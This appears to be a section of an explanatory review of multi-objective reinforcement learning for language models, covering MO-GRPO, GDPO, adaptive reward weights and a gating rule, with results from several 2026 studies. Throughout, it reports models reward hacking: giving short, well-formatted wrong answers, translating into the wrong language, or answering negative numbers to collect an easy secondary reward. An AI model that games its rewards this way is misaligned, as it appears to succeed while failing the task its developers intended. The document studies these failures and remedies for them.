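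Normalising each objective separately, as MO-GRPO does, also keeps some information that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two answers, one of which meets neither of two objectives. GRPO gives the other answer an advantage of 1 whether it meets one objective or both. MO-GRPO gives it 1 for meeting one and 2 for meeting both.

A later method, GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), also normalises each reward separately, and then normalises the combined result. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GRPO on mathematics. With equal weights on accuracy, format and length, the model's average accuracy fell from 55.9 per cent before training to 37.5 per cent with GRPO, but only to 52.5 per cent with GDPO, so GDPO's normalisation prevented most of the loss.

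Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO by training models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for estimated accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised the readability score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to write simple English, which scored well on readability because it contains no difficult Japanese words. GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the untrained model's in only 35.6 per cent of comparisons. When the model was trained with MO-GRPO instead, it scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy, and its translations were preferred in 68.8 per cent of comparisons.

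This failure occurred partly because the readability measure gave high scores to text in the wrong language. When the same model was trained to translate into Chinese, 68.7 per cent of its outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO. Adding a penalty for the wrong language cut GRPO's figure to 1.2 per cent and raised its win rate from 33.2 to 71.5 per cent. MO-GRPO reached a win rate of 71.7 per cent without the penalty, so fixing the measure helped about as much as normalising the rewards.

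The results on following general instructions are harder to interpret. One reward came from a reward model that tends to score long answers higher, and the other was higher for answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the Llama model's score on the first from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best behaviour when two important rewards conflict, but a method that taught the model nothing would have produced nearly the same scores.

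Normalisation also gives every reward about the same influence, which is wrong if safety matters more than style or if one reward model is less reliable. Ichihara and colleagues suggest adding weights after normalising, but did not test this.

### When training lowers one of its own objectives

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, study training that improves some of the objectives in a combined score while others get worse. They derive a condition for this from a simplified training step, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(h × s) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here s is the answer's combined score and h is a small step size. For small h, the step multiplies each probability by about 1 + h(s − s̄), where s̄ is the average score. The average value of an objective r therefore changes by about

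h × Cov(r, s).

The objective rises if answers that do well on it tend to have above-average combined scores, and falls if they tend to have below-average ones.

Suppose a model earns one point each for correctness, format and brevity. At first, 10 per cent of its answers are correct but long and badly formatted, 30 per cent are wrong but short and well formatted, and the rest earn nothing. The average score is 0.7. Correct answers earn 1 point, which is above average, so they become more common. The short, wrong answers earn 2 points and spread faster. If they make up half of all answers while 10 per cent are still correct, the average is 1.1. Correct answers are now below average, so accuracy starts to fall, even though the rewards have not changed.

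Lu and Jiang tested nine existing methods of combining objectives on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Some methods combined the rewards themselves, while others combined the model updates computed from each reward. On a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, eight of the nine methods improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, seven of the nine improved all three objectives, and only the ordinary weighted sum reduced accuracy.

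The model therefore mattered at least as much as the method. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can stall near a poor solution when, for example, the model initially gives the best answer very little probability. If so, a result from one small model is weak evidence about another, even with the same rewards and method.

One paper proposes raising an objective's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. On one set of mathematics problems, final accuracy was 0.435 with this method and 0.358 with the weighted sum. Accuracy still ended 0.101 below its peak, compared with 0.149 under the weighted sum.

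### Yuan and colleagues' trap

Yuan and colleagues observed the same pattern with rewards that do not conflict. Their model could earn up to one point each for answering correctly, using the required format and staying within a length limit. An answer kept the full length reward up to 2,800 tokens and lost it completely at 3,000. The best kind of answer, which was correct, well formatted and of ordinary length, therefore earned the maximum of 3 points.

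Between training steps 35 and 40, the average combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had switched to very short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 points. Once most answers in a group are like this, few correct ones remain for the algorithm to reinforce, so the model has little chance to recover.

To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues update the weights during training. For each reward, they keep running estimates of its mean m, its standard deviation s and the latest change in the mean, d. They then multiply three factors:

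- log(1 + exp(5(m̄ − m))), where m̄ is the average of the means, which is large when the reward lags behind the others;
- 1 + s/m, which is large when the reward is unstable relative to its mean;
- log(1 + exp(−5d)), which is large when the reward has stopped rising or is falling.

Finally, they rescale the products so that the weights average 1. The constants are the ones they used for mathematics.

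At step 40 of the run with fixed weights, accuracy was 0.09 and the other two rewards must have averaged about 0.94. With these values and no recent change, the formula gives accuracy a weight of about 2.87 and each of the others about 0.06. A correct answer that is neither short nor well formatted earns 2.87 points, while a short, well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.13. The method therefore trains almost entirely on accuracy whenever accuracy is far behind the other rewards.

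Yuan and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base. The table shows average scores out of 100 on three sets of mathematics problems. The third row shows an earlier method that gives more weight to rewards that have recently improved.

| Weights in training | Qwen3: accuracy | Qwen3: mean of the three scores | DeepSeek: accuracy | DeepSeek: mean of the three scores |
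|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.9 | 46.0 | 8.5 | 32.3 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 75.4 | 15.9 | 70.5 |
| Higher for improving rewards | 51.2 | 80.7 | 16.4 | 42.5 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 66.8 | 18.6 | 71.0 |

With fixed weights, Qwen3 lost a third of its accuracy, while DeepSeek's accuracy almost doubled. This may be because Qwen3 already solved more than half of the problems at the start, so its accuracy had further to fall. Adaptive weights gave the best accuracy on both models. On Qwen3, however, they gave a lower mean of the three scores than fixed weights did, so they were the better choice there only if accuracy mattered most.

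The comparison has no run that rewarded accuracy alone, so it can't show whether adapting the weights is better than dropping the other two rewards. Yuan and colleagues tried a fixed weight on accuracy twice that on each of the other rewards, and Qwen3 then reached 45.9 per cent. At that ratio, a correct answer that fails on both format and length earns only as much as a wrong answer that meets both requirements, so a heavier weight on accuracy might have done better.

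The main results also come from single training runs. Yuan and colleagues tried several settings, and the best gave Qwen3 an accuracy of 60.7 per cent. Two of the others left it slightly less accurate than before training, though every setting did much better than fixed equal weights.

Similar trade-offs appeared when the models answered questions with citations. On one set of questions, fixed weights raised a Llama model's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8. In one case, the model cited a passage containing the name it needed but left the name out of its answer. Adaptive weights raised the correctness score to 65.3 and the citation score to 77.0. In a third task, the rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly rose together, and adaptive weights improved Qwen3's average score only from 78.9 to 79.5.

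### Why a symmetric rule can favour the easy action

*Multi-Reward Hacking* gives a mathematical model in which the combined reward itself favours the wrong behaviour. The primary reward is for correctness and the secondary reward is for something easier, such as brevity, and each is either 0 or 1. The system chooses between an easy action, such as guessing briefly, and a hard action, such as working through the problem. A third action earns neither reward, and the system soon stops choosing it during training.

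The model has two parameters. The compatibility η is the probability that an action earns both rewards, and it is the same for the easy and the hard action. When the hard action does not earn both rewards, it still earns the primary reward with probability ρ.

| Outcome | Easy action | Hard action |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | η | η |
| Primary only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Secondary only | 1 − η | 0 |
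| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Let f be the aggregation rule, with the primary reward listed first. The easy action's average score is

ηf(1,1) + (1 − η)f(0,1),

and the hard action's is

ηf(1,1) + (1 − η)[ρf(1,0) + (1 − ρ)f(0,0)].

If the rule is symmetric, it treats the two rewards alike, so f(0,1) = f(1,0). Subtracting the second score from the first then gives the easy action's advantage in average score:

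(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

This is positive if η and ρ are both below 1 and the rule gives any credit for meeting one objective alone. Both actions earn the same amount from joint successes, but otherwise the easy action always earns one reward, while the hard action sometimes earns nothing.

When the score is the sum of the objectives, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the easy action scores 1.10 and the hard action 1.01, although the easy action is correct 10 per cent of the time and the hard one 91 per cent. The researchers prove that if training follows GRPO's average update, the system ends up always choosing the easy action, even if it initially prefers the hard one.

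The theorem covers every power mean with an exponent above 0 and equal weights, because these give some credit when only one objective is met. It excludes the product, for which f(1,0) and f(0,0) are both zero, so the easy action has no advantage and both actions score η. The product therefore gives the same score to an action that is correct 10 per cent of the time and one that is correct 91 per cent of the time. With rewards of 0 and 1, the geometric mean and the minimum are identical to the product, since all three equal 1 when both objectives are met and 0 otherwise. An experiment with the minimum therefore tests all three.

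### Experiments with an easy secondary reward

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on difficult mathematics problems. The primary reward was always for a correct answer. The secondary reward was either for using fewer than 200 tokens or for giving a negative number as the answer. The reward for negative numbers was a deliberately planted flaw, because only about 5 per cent of the problems have negative answers. The table shows the share of new problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

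| Reward in training | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 secondary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
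| Gate | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

Adding brevity to the correctness reward removed most of the benefit of training. Both models ended up giving bare guesses about nine tokens long. The larger model still did better than before training, but it had started very low. Its original answers averaged 497 tokens against a limit of 512, so the limit probably cut many of them off before they reached a conclusion.

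Normalising the rewards did not help, which suggests that their scale was not the main problem here. The log-sigmoid transform from the earlier section on training failed too. Each reward is always 0 or 1, so any function of it takes only two values. Applying the same increasing function to both rewards and adding the results therefore ranks answers exactly as the plain sum does, and the advantages are the same after GRPO's normalisation.

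With the brevity reward, taking the minimum did no better than taking the sum. With the negative-answer reward, the minimum gives no credit on the 95 per cent of problems whose correct answers are not negative, so it does nothing to preserve accuracy on them. The smaller model learned less than it did when rewarded for correctness alone, and the larger one gradually came to give negative answers to most problems.

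Accuracy can also collapse late in training. When the researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the sum of correctness and the negative-answer reward, its accuracy matched that of correctness-only training for most of the run, so a check halfway through would have found nothing wrong, but accuracy then fell to 0.044.

### Why a smaller weight may not help

One possible remedy is to lower the weight of the secondary reward. In the two-action model, the hard action has the higher average score whenever the secondary weight w is less than ρv, where v is the primary weight. With ρ = 0.5, any secondary weight below half the primary weight is low enough.

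However, GRPO can cancel the effect of the weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight answers to a difficult problem are wrong, but two are short. If brevity has a weight of 1, the short answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. The advantages are the same if the weight is 0.1 or 0.001. On difficult problems like this one, reducing the weight therefore doesn't reduce the pressure towards short answers.

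The smaller model collapsed with the negative-answer reward at every secondary weight from 0.1 to 0.5. At a weight of 0.1, the larger model avoided collapse with that reward but collapsed with the brevity reward. A variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division, so smaller weights should work better with it. However, the researchers tried it only with equal weights, and it also failed.

### The gate and its limits

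The researchers' remedy is a gate. If P and S are the primary and secondary rewards and λ is a positive number, the combined reward is

P(1 + λS)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the value used in the main experiments, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer earns 0.5 and a correct short one earns 1. In the two-action model, the hard action now has the higher average score whenever ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. If every answer to a problem is wrong, all the rewards are 0, so brevity no longer affects training on that problem.

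With the brevity reward, the larger model scored 0.581 using the gate and 0.220 using the sum. Training on correctness alone gave a higher score, 0.634, but the gate's answers were 44 per cent shorter than those from that training. The gate also worked when the models wrote computer programs and the secondary reward was for speed. The smaller model solved 35.5 per cent of the problems within four attempts using the gate, compared with 9.6 per cent using the sum and 32.5 per cent after training on correctness alone.

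A gated score still trades off correctness against brevity. With λ = 1, a short attempt scores higher on average than a long one if its chance of being correct is more than half the long one's. This may explain why the larger model's single-attempt accuracy was 0.438 after training with the gate, compared with 0.503 after training on correctness alone. After training with the gate, 39 per cent of the smaller model's answers were short and wrong. A smaller λ should reduce the incentive for such attempts, but accuracy showed no clear trend in tests with values from 0.25 to 4.

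The gate had less of an advantage on Llama models, which received the secondary reward for answers under 128 tokens. Training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 0.766 on the models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, while the gate gave 0.657 and 0.627 respectively. The plain sum gave 0.55 to 0.62 on the 8-billion-parameter model, because the model learned to reason briefly instead of guessing.

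The gate also requires one primary objective. This is natural for mathematics, where a short wrong answer is useless, but less so for a chatbot that must be both helpful and harmless. If it is unclear which reward should come first, the researchers suggest training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes the model least. They reason that training on a reward with an easy shortcut soon produces answers the original model would hardly ever have written. This test selected correctness in every experiment, but the secondary rewards were all artificial and easy to exploit. A real reward could leave the model almost unchanged and still be a poor measure of the true goal.

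### Telling a bad optimum from a trap

Accuracy may be low because the combined reward is highest for an inaccurate model, or because training got stuck before reaching a better one. Developers can check whether training got stuck by scoring the failed model and a more accurate one with the combined reward. If the more accurate model scores higher, training missed a better solution. If it scores lower, the failed model has the higher reward, at least compared with that alternative.

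The summed score in the negative-answer experiment seems to have a bad optimum. After training on the sum, the larger Qwen model gave negative answers every time and was correct on 3.4 per cent of attempts, for an average total of 1.03. With the gate, it was correct on 51 per cent of attempts and gave negative answers on 4.1 per cent, for an average total of 0.55. Because the less accurate model had the higher total, more successful training on the sum would not have favoured the accurate one.

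In Yuan and colleagues' Qwen3 results, training with fixed weights seems to have got stuck below a score it could have reached. GRPO with fixed weights gave a mean score of 75.4, while the method that favours improving rewards started from the same model and reached 80.7, with higher accuracy. GDPO with equal weights was 15 points more accurate than GRPO, but its mean score was 74.9, so a developer who watched only the combined score would have seen almost no difference between the two.

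The brevity experiments include both kinds of result. On the larger Qwen model, the sum was higher for the model that guessed (1.21) than for the one trained with the gate (1.14). But the gated model did better on the minimum, because 33 per cent of its answers were both short and correct, compared with 21 per cent for the model trained on the minimum itself. Training on the minimum had therefore missed a solution that scored higher on the minimum.

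One of the Llama results seems to be due to chance. The sum and the log-sigmoid transform give identical advantages when rewards are 0 or 1, yet the 8-billion-parameter model learned to reason briefly when trained with the sum and to guess when trained with the transform. Both runs produced mostly short answers, so the model that reasoned had the higher total reward. The theorem does not describe this case well because it assumes that no action earns both rewards more often than guessing does, and brief reasoning does earn both more often.

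This comparison can reveal a trap but cannot rule one out, because nobody may have found the best model yet. Fixing a bad optimum requires a different rule, but avoiding a trap may require only a different route, such as weights that change during training or a new run from the same starting point.

### A new failure or a familiar one

*Multi-Reward Hacking* argues, as do Yuan and colleagues, that combining rewards can cause reward hacking even when each reward is valid. The experiments support the causal claim, because the Qwen models learned well from correctness alone and collapsed when the researchers added a reward for brevity. But the brevity reward is valid only in a limited sense. People want correct answers to be short, and a short wrong answer is usually worth no more to them than a long wrong one. An equally weighted sum rewards brevity just as much when the answer is wrong, so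 it misstates the goal even if correctness and length are measured perfectly.

A bad optimum of this kind is therefore ordinary misspecification, with the error in the rule that combines the scores rather than in the measurements. It fits Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward, since the sum and the true goal rank two policies in opposite orders. A developer could cause the same problem with a single reward that gives one point for a correct long answer, one for a wrong short answer and two for a correct short answer. Ordinary GRPO uses only the total, so training would be identical.

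The trap is harder to classify as misspecification, because Yuan and colleagues' summed reward was highest for correct, well-formatted answers of acceptable length. The problem was that it also gave too much credit to answers that were easier to learn. A single reward with generous partial credit could create the same trap, but each added reward that wrong answers can easily earn increases that partial credit, so combining objectives makes the trap more likely.
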